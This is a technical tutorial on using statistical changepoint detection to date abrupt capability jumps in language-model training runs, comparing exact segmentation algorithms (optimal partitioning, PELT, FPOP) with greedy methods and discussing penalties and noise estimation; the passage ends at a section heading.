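# Changepoint detection for locating abrupt capability jumps in training runs: exact and greedy segmentation compared

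## What is a changepoint in a training run?

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding where the behavior of an ordered series of measurements changes. It dates to the 1950s, when the aim was to detect shifts in the average of some quantity in industrial quality control (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018, *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*). Climatologists, geneticists and speech engineers have since adopted it. It is also useful for studying neural networks. A network that fails at a task early in training may succeed later, and researchers want to know when the change happened and whether it happened at a particular moment at all.

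A changepoint is a position in a series after which the series behaves differently in statistical terms. If the series records a network's error or test scores during training, a changepoint corresponds to a training step at which the network may have gained a capability. Statisticians search for changepoints in two main ways. Exact segmentation guarantees the best set of changepoints under a stated criterion. Greedy detection adds changepoints one at a time, choosing the best one available each time, and never revises earlier choices.

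### The records of a run

A training run is a long sequence of small adjustments to a network's weights. At each step, a program passes a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that is high when the network predicted the examples badly), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). A training metric is any number that researchers record repeatedly during the run.

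The training program computes the loss anyway, so recording it takes no extra computation, and the log can be very long. According to *OLMo*, the Allen Institute for AI's code repository for a family of open language models, the first stage of training ran to step 1,907,359 for the one-billion-parameter model and to step 596,057 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Evaluation scores are much scarcer than loss values. Testing whether a model could do arithmetic at step 40,000 requires a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at that step, and someone has to run a set of arithmetic questions on it. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of 16 open language models with 154 checkpoints each. These include the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Among the earlier suites in the paper's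 comparison, none offered more than 30 checkpoints for every one of its models, and some offered one or two. A run with 143,000 loss values therefore yields at most 154 evaluation scores, and often a few dozen.

Uneven checkpoint spacing can make steady improvement look like a sudden change. A standard changepoint algorithm uses only the values and their order, not the training steps at which they were recorded. In the Pythia schedule, the third and fourth checkpoints are two steps apart, while the twelfth and thirteenth are 1,000 steps apart. If a score improved by the same amount at every step, its values listed by checkpoint would look almost flat for the first twelve entries, which cover only 1,000 steps, and would then start to climb because the later checkpoints are farther apart.

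Researchers also can't always go back for the checkpoints they lack. AI2 later reran the start of one training run so that others could study the early dynamics, and released the checkpoints as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The set has one checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. But large training runs are not deterministic, and AI2 warns that the rerun is not identical to the original, although both started from the same untrained network. A jump at step 14,000 of the rerun may therefore not have occurred at that step in the original.

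### The basic model

Most of the theory starts from a very simple picture of the data. In the notation of Romano (2024), in *MATH337*, a set of university lecture notes on changepoint detection, each observation is a signal plus noise:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded value at position $t$, $\mu_t$ is the underlying mean there, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. The noise terms are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. They are also independent, so knowing that one value is above its mean doesn't help predict whether the next will be. In this piecewise-constant model, the mean stays constant except at a few unknown positions $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_m$, where it moves to a new level. A segment is the data between two neighbouring changepoints, or between a changepoint and an end of the series. A jump is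 a changepoint where the mean shifts abruptly.

Here, $\tau$ is the last position before the change, so the new mean first applies at $\tau + 1$. Romano cautions that the literature is inconsistent and that some people call $\tau + 1$ the changepoint. The difference is negligible in a log with one entry per step, but with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the two conventions place the change 1,000 steps apart.

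Real learning curves do other things besides jump. The invented eight-value series below show the patterns that matter most. The last two have no noise, so their shapes are easier to see.

| Pattern | Values | Underlying behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One flat segment | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | The mean stays at 0.2 |
| Jump | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 | The mean moves from 0.2 to 0.9 after the fourth value, so $\tau = 4$ |
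| Drift | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | The level rises by 0.1 each time, with no jump anywhere |
| Change of slope | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | The rise per value goes from 0.05 to 0.15 after the fourth value |

Drift is gradual movement of a metric within a segment. It is the awkward case, because a method that has only flat segments to work with will still profit from cutting it up. Take the sum of squared distances between the values and their mean as the measure of misfit. For the jump series, one flat line leaves a misfit of 1.02, and two flat lines, one for each half, leave 0.04. For the drift series the same cut in the middle reduces the misfit from 0.42 to 0.10. That is a smaller gain but a large one all the same, and there is no jump to find. (Series can also change in variance while the mean stays put, which the basic model rules out by fixing $\sigma^2$.)

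### How many changes, and where

Anyone who fits this model has to decide how many changepoints there are and where they go. Software reports both answers at once, but they can be wrong in different ways. Truong and colleagues treat the problem with a known number of changes separately from the problem with an unknown number. If an analyst knows that there are exactly two changepoints, they only need to pick the two positions that give the best fit. If the number is unknown, they can't choose it by fit alone, because an extra changepoint never makes the fit worse and the best-fitting answer puts one after every value. Analysts therefore add a penalty for each changepoint to the fitting error and minimise the total. If the penalty is too small, they get changepoints that are only noise, and if it is too large, they miss real changes.

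Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, analyze a single jump in the basic model. Longer stretches of data on either side make it easier to establish that a jump happened, because the two averages become more precise. They do little to fix its position, because only the values close to the jump carry much information about that. In their simulations of a jump equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the estimated position was uncertain by about as many positions with 400 values as with 100. It can therefore be clear beyond reasonable doubt from a training log that a metric jumped, but unclear at which step.

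Changepoint methods also differ in when they analyse the data. Offline, or retrospective, methods start once the whole series is available, so they can use the data on both sides of a suspected change. Online methods process each value as it arrives and try to raise an alarm soon after a change. Statisticians also call this sequential or quickest change detection, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* surveys it. Online methods have to trade delay against false alarms, because the later values that would confirm or rule out a change are not yet available. A team that wants to halt a run when a dangerous skill appears needs an online method. Dating a capability in a finished run is a retrospective problem, and exact segmentation and binary segmentation, the standard greedy method, are tools for it. Cho and Kirch, in *Data segmentation algorithms*, describe the canonical form of the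 retrospective problem as detecting and localising several changes in the mean of a single series.

### Induction heads and grokking

Two cases of abrupt learning recur in this literature, and the first is the formation of induction heads in language models. An attention head is a model component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier in the text, it makes B more likely after the next A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Loss at the 500th token went from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) below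 loss at the 50th to about 0.4 nats below, and the gap then stayed at that level.

Grokking is sudden generalisation long after a network has memorised its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all division problems modulo 97. The network solved nearly all the training problems in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of solving the others until step 100,000, and needed close to 1,000,000 steps to solve nearly all of them.

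Neither case is quite a jump in the sense of the basic model. In the overall training loss of Olsson and colleagues, the arrival of induction heads appears as a small bump where the loss falls more steeply than before and after, so the slope changes twice. The advantage from earlier text comes closer to a jump between two flat levels, so the type of changepoint to look for depends on the metric. With grokking, how abrupt the change looks depends on the axis. The climb looks sudden after a long flat stretch when plotted against the logarithm of the step, but it takes up roughly nine-tenths of the run when counted in steps.

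### Why the step matters

Researchers often want to date a changepoint so they can explain a capability by something inside the network. If a circuit forms and a skill appears at the same step, that is some evidence of a connection, but the evidence is weaker when the dates are imprecise. Olsson and colleagues concede that they had only 15 points in time for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising. Even the Pythia checkpoint schedule would be coarse for this purpose. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,190 to step 2,380 and contain only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

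With the models released by Biderman and colleagues, a researcher who has reliably located a changepoint can also look up what the model was training on just before it. All of these models were trained on public text in a fixed order, and the release includes tools that reconstruct each batch.

Comparing runs also requires dating the jump in each one. Power and colleagues used the step at which accuracy on the unseen problems first reached 99%. They found that, when the network had about 25 to 30% of the problems to train on, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Their 99% rule defines an emergence point, the training step at which a capability appeared according to a stated rule. A changepoint is another way to date emergence, and it may fall at a different step. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues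 (2025) give a theory of this timing for induction heads. They find that, in a minimal version of the task, the time until a head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Testing a law like that on an ordinary run requires a stable dating rule. The same is true of testing the finding in *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs, that an early phase of learning occurs consistently across model sizes, apart from a few outlier runs.

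Dating capability jumps also matters for safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a capability can appear with a little more training, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. They add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers identified the sign in a finished model and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. Claims about early warning depend on accurate dating, since the lead time is the difference between the date of the sign and the date of the jump, but dating a jump after the fact will not prevent a surprise.

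### What the method takes for granted

Treating a changepoint found by an algorithm as the point where a model gained a capability requires three assumptions, all of which are questionable for learning curves.

The assumption that noise is independent is the easiest to overlook. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and usually answer the same test questions, so a lucky score at one tends to be followed by a lucky score at the next, and a run of lucky scores looks like a new level. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) observe that almost all methods for detecting changes in the mean assume independent noise and a constant mean between changes. When either assumption fails, these methods can report far too many changepoints at their default settings. Their opening example is a series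 of some 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered down a bore-hole, in which a standard method with standard settings found many more rock layers than the data warranted.

The basic model assumes that each segment is flat, which is clearly wrong for training loss because the loss falls for most of the run. The model can represent a steady fall only as a series of steps.

A changepoint method locates changes in a metric, so the remaining assumption is that the metric tracks the capability. No statistical refinement can guarantee this. Barez and colleagues describe how an average loss can decline smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. A score that gives no credit for partly correct answers can also jump while the model improves gradually.

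## How does exact segmentation find the best set of changepoints?

Exact segmentation needs a formula that scores a set of changepoints and a search that finds the best set without checking every possible set. Both are simplest in the basic model, where the mean is constant within each segment and the noise is independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$.

### The penalised cost

Suppose an analyst proposes changepoints at $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_m$, and set $\tau_0 = 0$ and $\tau_{m+1} = n$. Under the basic model the likelihood of the data is a product of $n$ normal densities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and multiplying by −2 gives

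$$-2\log L = n\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\;\sum_{i=\tau_{j-1}+1}^{\tau_j}(y_i-\mu_j)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of segment $j$. If the analyst knows $\sigma^2$, the term $n\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ is the same for every proposal and has no effect on which one wins. The best value for $\mu_j$ is the average of the data in the segment. What remains is the residual sum of squares divided by $\sigma^2$, so the cost of a segment that runs from position $t+1$ to position $s$ is

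$$C(t+1..s) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=t+1}^{s}(y_i-\bar y)^2,$$

with $\bar y$ the average over that segment. With a penalty $\beta$ for each changepoint, the total to minimise is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\tau_{j-1}+1..\tau_j) + \beta m.$$

A changepoint belongs to the best segmentation only if removing it would raise the residual sum of squares by at least $\beta\sigma^2$. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, allow the penalty to be any function of the number of changepoints, but say that a fixed amount per changepoint is by far the most common choice in practice. A standard amount is $\beta = 2\log n$, which comes from Schwarz's information criterion as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) write it in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation Chapter*.

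Some papers, including *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues, 2014), omit the factor of 2 in front of the log-likelihood. This halves all costs, so $\beta$ must be halved too. An analyst who keeps $\beta = 2\log n$ in a program that uses this convention doubles the penalty relative to the costs.

### Too many segmentations to try

A series of $n$ values has $n-1$ gaps between neighbours, and each gap either holds a changepoint or doesn't, so there are $2^{n-1}$ possible segmentations. Six values have 32, few enough to check by hand. The 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model have $2^{153}$, or about $10^{46}$. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than $10^{37}$ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (less than $10^{18}$ seconds).

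Fixing the number of changepoints in advance makes it practical to try every placement only when the series is short. There are 585,276 ways to place three changepoints among 154 checkpoints, which is few enough to check them all, but nearly $5 \times 10^{14}$ ways to place them in a loss log of 143,000 steps.

Exact segmentation can search all $10^{46}$ segmentations without scoring each one separately because they share segments. A start and an end determine a segment, so 154 checkpoints contain only $154 \times 155 / 2 = 11{,}935$ different segments. The total for any segmentation is the sum of its segments' costs plus the penalties.

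### Optimal partitioning

Jackson, Scargle and colleagues (2003) used this additivity in *An Algorithm for Optimal Partitioning of Data on an Interval* to develop the algorithm statisticians call optimal partitioning. It works because each part of a best segmentation is itself the best segmentation of the data it covers. Suppose the best segmentation of 154 checkpoints has a changepoint at position 80. If another segmentation of the first 80 checkpoints had a lower total, we could substitute it, leave everything after position 80 unchanged, and lower the total for all 154. But that total was already the lowest possible, so no better segmentation of the first 80 exists.

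Let $F(s)$ be the lowest total for the first $s$ values alone, and suppose that the last changepoint before $s$ is at $t$. The values up to $t$ then contribute $F(t)$, the final segment contributes $C(t+1..s)$, and the changepoint at $t$ contributes $\beta$. Nobody knows $t$ in advance, so the algorithm tries every candidate:

$$F(s) = \min_{0 \le t < s}\bigl[F(t) + C(t+1..s) + \beta\bigr], \qquad F(0) = -\beta.$$

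The candidate $t = 0$ means no changepoint. The formula still adds $\beta$ for this candidate, so the starting value is set to cancel it.

The algorithm computes $F(s)$ for $s = 1, 2, \dots, n$ in order, storing each value with the candidate $t$ that achieved it. It then recovers the changepoints in reverse order. The candidate stored at position $n$ is the last changepoint, the candidate stored at that position is the one before it, and so on until the stored candidate is 0.

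Position $s$ has $s$ candidates, so the whole search takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations, one for each possible segment. An evaluation takes the same short time for long segments as for short ones if the program keeps running totals of the values and of their squares, because

$$\sigma^2\, C(t+1..s) = \sum_{i=t+1}^{s} y_i^2 - \frac{1}{s-t}\Bigl(\sum_{i=t+1}^{s} y_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The running time therefore grows as $n^2$ rather than $2^{n-1}$, and the method still finds the true minimum.

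Jackson and colleagues also point out that the calculation can start before all the data arrive, since $F(s)$ depends only on values up to $s$. A program could extend the search by one position each time a training run logs a new loss. The changepoints it reports along the way are provisional, because the trail starts again from each new value and may pass through different positions than before.

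### Six values by hand

The table uses the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 2\log 6 \approx 3.58$. Each entry is $F(t) + C(t+1..s) + \beta$, and the smallest entry in row $s$ is $F(s)$. The brackets matter only for PELT, the faster algorithm described below.

| $s$ | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | $t=5$ | $F(s)$ | Best $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | | | 0 | 0 |
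| 2 | 0 | 3.58 | | | | | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 | | | | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 9.58 | 8.08 | 3.58 | | | 3.58 | 3 |
| 5 | 10.80 | (12.58) | (9.58) | 3.58 | 7.17 | | 3.58 | 3 |
| 6 | (13.50) | (14.38) | (10.33) | 3.58 | 7.17 | 7.17 | 3.58 | 3 |

The first three rows are dull because the data are flat. One segment fits them perfectly, and any changepoint would waste a penalty.

Row 4 covers the values 0, 0, 0, 3. With no changepoint, their mean is 0.75 and the residual sum of squares is 6.75. A changepoint after the first value leaves 0, 0, 3 as the final segment, with a residual sum of squares of 6, and the penalty brings the total to 9.58. A changepoint after the third value makes both segments flat, so the total is just the penalty, 3.58. From row 4 on, $t = 3$ gives the lowest total. By row 6, the total is 13.50 with no changepoint and still 3.58 with a changepoint at $t = 3$.

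We find the changepoints by working back from the bottom row. The best $t$ for position 6 is 3, and the best $t$ for position 3 is 0, so the series has one changepoint, at $\tau = 3$.

The algorithm accepted that changepoint after processing a single 3, which is a reason for caution. In the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, the best segmentation with the same penalty puts a changepoint on either side of the 3, for a total of 7.17 against 7.50 with no changepoints. A one-step spike in a training loss could produce the same result. Both Jackson and colleagues and Killick and colleagues note that the algorithm is easy to adapt to a minimum segment length. With a minimum of two values per segment, the best segmentation of this series has no changepoints.

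### PELT

Most of the candidates that optimal partitioning tries are hopeless. By row 6 of the table there is no sense in still asking whether the last changepoint came after the first value. PELT, the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, is optimal partitioning with a rule for throwing such candidates out. After it has computed $F(s)$, it drops candidate $t$ for good if

$$F(t) + C(t+1..s) > F(s).$$

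The rule relies on one property of the cost, namely that splitting a segment never makes it more expensive. The residual sum of squares has this property, because two averages always fit at least as well as one. The proof takes two lines. For any later position $T$,

$$\begin{aligned}
F(t) + C(t+1..T) + \beta &\ge F(t) + C(t+1..s) + C(s+1..T) + \beta \\
&> F(s) + C(s+1..T) + \beta.
\end{aligned}$$

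The upper line splits the final segment at $s$, and the lower line applies the pruning condition, which gives the total for a last changepoint at $s$. So $s$ is a better last changepoint than $t$ at every later position, whatever values arrive in between, and $t$ can never again be the best candidate.

The entries in the table include a $\beta$ for the changepoint at $t$, so the rule drops a candidate when its entry is more than $\beta$ above the smallest entry in the row. Starting a new segment at $s$ would add only one $\beta$ to the segmentation with the smallest entry, so a candidate that is already further behind than that isn't worth continuing.

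In row 4, the smallest entry is 3.58 and the limit is 7.17. PELT drops candidates 1 and 2 because their entries, 9.58 and 8.08, exceed the limit. Candidate 0 stays, at 6.75, because a single 3 in the data might still be noise. In row 5 its entry rises to 10.80, so PELT drops it too. Candidate 4 is exactly at the limit in row 5 and stays, because the published pseudocode keeps ties. PELT computes 16 of the 21 entries and skips the five in brackets. It gives the same answer as optimal partitioning because it removes only candidates that could not have been optimal.

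### When pruning saves time

On six values the saving is trivial. On long series it depends on how often the data change.

After a real jump, every candidate from before it has a final segment that includes values from both levels. Each new value adds to that segment's misfit, and the candidate soon falls more than $\beta$ behind the best one and is dropped. Most of the remaining candidates come after the last jump. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz conclude that the work at each position is then on the order of the segment length, instead of growing with the length of the series.

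Killick and colleagues prove that the expected running time is at most proportional to $n$ under certain conditions, mainly about the changepoints. Segment lengths must come from a distribution that stays the same as the series grows and seldom yields very long segments, so the number of changepoints rises in proportion to $n$. Giving segments their own means must also improve the fit, on average, by more than the penalty. The theorem assumes that the penalty $\beta$ is constant, so it doesn't cover the usual choice of $2\log n$. In their simulations, the running time was still linear with a penalty of this kind and one changepoint per hundred values. It was not linear when the series had only two changepoints regardless of its length, although PELT was still much faster than plain optimal partitioning.

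Few changes are a problem because PELT can't prune within a segment. Suppose that the best segmentations of the first $t$ values and of the first $s$ values have the same last changepoint, $r$. Then

$$F(t) + C(t+1..s) = F(r) + \beta + C(r+1..t) + C(t+1..s) \le F(r) + \beta + C(r+1..s) = F(s),$$

and candidate $t$ stays. The list of candidates keeps growing until the next jump. Runge, Truong and Querné (2025), in *DUST*, saw the extreme case when they ran PELT on 10,000 simulated values without any change, looking for changes in mean and variance. It did not drop a single candidate.

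Most training runs should be closer to this case than to the favourable one, if the jumps of interest are as rare as the formation of induction heads. Assume that PELT drops old candidates promptly after each jump. With $k$ equal segments it then does about $1/k$ of the work of optimal partitioning. For a log of 143,000 losses, the full search takes 10.2 billion evaluations. A jump every thousand steps would reduce that to about 72 million, while three evenly spaced jumps would leave 2.6 billion. A single jump at step 2,000, roughly where induction heads would form in a Pythia run, would spare only about 3% of the work. (A steadily falling loss may speed PELT up, but only by supplying false changepoints to prune with.)

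The choice of algorithm matters little for checkpoint series, because a program can do 11,935 evaluations in a tiny fraction of a second, with or without pruning. It starts to matter with step-level loss logs, especially when an analyst wants to segment many of them or repeat the search with many penalties.

### Fixing the number of changepoints

An older exact method, segment neighbourhood search, uses no penalty during the search. It finds the best segmentation with no changepoints, with one, with two, and so on up to a chosen maximum $K$. If $F_k(s)$ is the lowest cost of the first $s$ values with exactly $k$ changepoints, then

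$$F_k(s) = \min_{t}\bigl[F_{k-1}(t) + C(t+1..s)\bigr], \qquad F_0(s) = C(1..s).$$

This is the same recursion with a counter in place of the penalty. The algorithm runs through the series once for each $k$, so it takes about $K$ times as much computation as optimal partitioning. If $K$ grows in proportion to $n$, the running time grows with the cube of $n$.

In exchange, the analyst sees the best segmentation for each number of changepoints and can apply any penalty afterwards, including one that isn't proportional to that number. For the six-value series, the cost is 13.5 with no changepoint and 0 with one, so a second changepoint can't lower it further. Seeing the full set of results is often more informative than seeing one segmentation at one value of $\beta$. With 154 checkpoints and up to ten changepoints, computing them takes at most about 130,000 evaluations, so there is little reason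 to skip this step.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz stress that the best set of $k$ changepoints need not contain the best set for a smaller $k$. For the values 0, 2, 3, 5, the best single changepoint is in the middle and leaves a residual sum of squares of 4. The best two changepoints are after the first and third values, not in the middle, and leave 0.5. Keeping the middle changepoint and adding the best second one would leave 2.

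### Functional pruning

PELT judges a candidate by its cost at the best mean for the final segment. FPOP (Functional Pruning Optimal Partitioning), which Maidstone and colleagues introduced, looks at all possible means. For each candidate it stores the total as a function of the final segment's mean $\mu$:

$$q_t(\mu) = F(t) + \beta + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=t+1}^{s}(y_i-\mu)^2.$$

Each of these functions is a parabola, except the one for the newest candidate, $t = s$, which is a flat line at $F(s)+\beta$ because its final segment has no data yet. FPOP keeps a candidate only if its curve is the lowest at some $\mu$. A new value adds the same amount, $(y_{s+1}-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, to every curve at a given $\mu$, so the order of the existing curves at that $\mu$ never changes. A candidate whose curve is lowest nowhere therefore cannot become the lowest later.

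In the six-value series, FPOP drops candidate 1 at position 2, while PELT keeps it until position 4. At position 2, the curve for candidate 1 is $3.58 + \mu^2$, and the line for the newest candidate is 3.58. The curve touches the line at $\mu = 0$ and is above it everywhere else. At $\mu = 0$, candidate 0 is lower than both, with a value of 0, so candidate 1 is not the lowest at any $\mu$. FPOP drops candidate 2 at position 3 for the same reason. In total, FPOP considers 12 candidates, compared with 16 for PELT and 21 for optimal partitioning.

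Maidstone and colleagues prove that FPOP always drops a candidate changepoint no later than PELT does. Unlike PELT, FPOP can prune within a segment, so it stays fast when changes are rare. In simulated series of 200,000 values, FPOP was faster than PELT at every number of changepoints they tried. On 4,467 DNA series from tumours, with up to 153,662 values each, FPOP was generally faster than PELT and took about twice as long as binary segmentation.

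But FPOP is less widely applicable because it has to track the values of $\mu$ for which each candidate is lowest. With one parameter per segment, these values form intervals on a line, but if the variance can change too, they become irregular regions in a plane. Runge and colleagues designed DUST to get around this problem. It computes a lower bound on a candidate's total over the region where that candidate is lowest, without mapping the region, and drops the candidate if even this bound exceeds $F(s)+\beta$. In the simulation where PELT dropped nothing, DUST had fewer than 3% of the candidates left at the end.

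Runge and colleagues also measured the longest series each method could segment in ten seconds on a laptop. The test series had ten segments of equal length, with means alternating between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 1.

| Method | Finds the true minimum | Values segmented in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal partitioning | Yes | About 120,000 |
| FPOP | Yes | About 30 million |
| DUST | Yes | About 42 million |
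| Binary segmentation | Not guaranteed | About 75 million |

If the time for optimal partitioning grows with the square of the length, a Pythia log of 143,000 losses would take about 14 seconds on the same machine. The 1,907,359-step log of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model would take about 42 minutes, while FPOP would process it in around a second. Speed used to be the main argument for greedy detection, but it is now a weak one for finding changes in the mean of a single training metric.

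Runge and colleagues construct a continually increasing series in which no pruning rule can drop any candidate without risking a wrong answer, so the search takes quadratic time again. Real data are unlikely to follow their formula, but the example shows that exact segmentation is not guaranteed to be fast.

### What "exact" means

The word "exact" describes only the optimisation. These algorithms return the segmentation with the lowest total of cost plus penalty, using the cost function and penalty the analyst chose. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) calls the solutions optimal "under a given cost function". A different cost function or penalty can change the exact answer for the same data. For example, the exact segmentation of 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 has no changepoint when the penalty $\beta$ is above 13.5.

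The earlier drift series rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.9 without a jump. Suppose an analyst takes the noise to have a standard deviation of 0.05 and sets $\beta = 2\log 8 \approx 4.16$. One flat segment has a total of 168, while the minimum is 20.5, for four segments of two values each. Exact segmentation therefore reports three jumps. No other set of changepoints has a lower total, but the jumps are false because the method assumes that segments are flat.

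The assumption of independent noise can mislead in the same way. Grantham and colleagues discuss the global temperature record, in which warming sped up around 1974 and later seemed to surge again. Neighbouring values in the record have a correlation of about 0.53. Once the model includes this correlation, the later surge is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. A better search could not have exposed the error, because an exact algorithm minimises whatever cost it is given, even one that treats correlated noise as independent.

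## How are the cost and the penalty chosen, and how small a jump can be found?

The penalty determines the smallest jump an exact search can find, and the cost determines how the method treats spikes and changes in the noise, both of which occur in training logs.

### Where the standard penalty comes from

Penalties are easiest to compare when the cost is the residual sum of squares, not divided by $\sigma^2$. The standard penalty is then $\beta = 2\sigma^2\log n$. This is equivalent to the $2\log n$ in the six-value example, because multiplying both the cost and the penalty by $\sigma^2$ doesn't change which segmentation has the lowest penalized cost.

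Schwarz's information criterion (SIC), also known as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is a general rule for choosing between statistical models. As Grantham and colleagues give it, SIC adds $\log n$ to $-2\log L$ for every parameter the model estimates. Each jump adds two parameters, its position and the mean after it. The penalty for each jump is therefore $2\log n$, or $2\sigma^2\log n$ on the scale of the residual sum of squares.

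The behaviour of pure noise gives a more convincing reason for this amount. Take a series with a constant mean of zero and no jumps. Giving the values from $i+1$ to $j$ a mean of their own lowers the residual sum of squares by

$$\frac{(\epsilon_{i+1}+\dots+\epsilon_j)^2}{j-i}.$$

Some stretch will always look unusual by chance, and the penalty has to outweigh the most unusual one. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz present a lemma of Yao's from 1988 that bounds the reduction in cost from all stretches at once. If the noise is independent and normal, the largest reduction stays below $2(1+\delta)\sigma^2\log n$, for any positive $\delta$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A series has about $n^2/2$ stretches, and the bound would have to be about $4\sigma^2\log n$ if their averages were independent. Because the stretches overlap so heavily, the bound is hardly higher than for the $n$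 single values.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz conclude that $2\sigma^2\log n$ is essentially the smallest penalty for which the proof works. Larger penalties that grow more slowly than $n$ also lead to the right number of changepoints as $n$ becomes large, but they miss more of the small jumps at smaller $n$.

Other criteria use different penalties. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2014) lists the common ones in terms of the number of parameters each changepoint adds. That number is two in every row of the table except the second, which excludes the changepoint's position.

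| Criterion | Penalty per changepoint, divided by $\sigma^2$ | 154 checkpoints | 143,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike (AIC) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| BIC, counting only the new mean | $\log n$ | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Hannan–Quinn | $4\log\log n$ | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| SIC | $2\log n$ | 10.1 | 23.7 |
| Modified BIC, one changepoint in the middle | $3\log n - 2\log 2$ | 13.7 | 34.2 |

The AIC penalty doesn't grow with the length of the series, although a longer series has more positions where noise can look like a jump. In pure noise, a split at a position chosen in advance lowers the residual sum of squares by more than the AIC penalty of $4\sigma^2$ about one time in 22, and a series of 154 scores has 153 positions to try. With the SIC penalty for a series of that length, the chance at each position is about one in 660. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz report that AIC often finds far too many changes in practice.

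The second row can mislead anyone who selects a penalty by the name "BIC", because sources define it differently. Truong and colleagues, whose review accompanies the Python library ruptures, give the BIC penalty for a change in mean as $\sigma^2\log n$, which is half the usual amount.

The modified BIC penalty also depends on where the changepoints are. In the same units, the penalty for $m$ changepoints is $3m\log n$ plus the sum of $\log(\text{segment length}/n)$ over all segments. This sum is largest when the segments are equally long, so the criterion penalises evenly spaced changepoints the most, although Truong and colleagues write that it favours them. With 154 checkpoints, the penalty is 13.7 for one changepoint in the middle but only 10.1 for one after the first value. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that the criterion does less well when it guides the search itself, because it prefers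 short segments. This preference makes it poorly suited to loss logs with spikes.

### Estimating the noise

All of these penalties need a value for $\sigma$. The standard deviation of the whole series is a bad estimate because it includes the jumps as well as the noise. For the earlier eight-value series with a jump from 0.2 to 0.9, it is 0.38, while the standard deviation around the segment means is only 0.08.

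The usual solution is to look at the differences between neighbouring values, $d_t = y_{t+1} - y_t$. Within a segment the mean cancels out, and the difference of two independent values has variance $2\sigma^2$. A jump affects only one difference, so a median can ignore it:

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{1.483}{\sqrt 2}\,\operatorname{median}\bigl|\,d_t - \operatorname{median}(d)\,\bigr|.$$

The factor 1.483 converts the median distance into a standard deviation, but only for normal noise. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz tested the estimate on simulated series of 300 values with two jumps. With normal noise, exact segmentation found the right number of changepoints in 99 of 100 series. With Laplace noise, which has the same variance but more extreme values, it did so in only 29, and it reported nearly five changepoints on average. Most of the damage came from an estimate of $\sigma$ that was too low, since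 using the true value raised the count to 63. An alternative is to subtract a moving median from the series and take the variance of what remains. In their simulations with Laplace noise, this gave the same changepoints as the true variance every time. The window must be short enough that most of its values come from one segment. (Positive autocorrelation also makes the difference-based estimate too low, and needs a correction of its own.)

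The formula can also fail on test scores. If a model scores exactly 0% at most checkpoints, more than half of the differences are zero. The noise estimate and the penalty are then zero too, so the search puts a changepoint wherever the score changes. For a test of $N$ questions, an analyst can instead calculate the sampling noise, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ at accuracy $p$. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the noise is 1.58 percentage points.

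### A bare number is not a penalty

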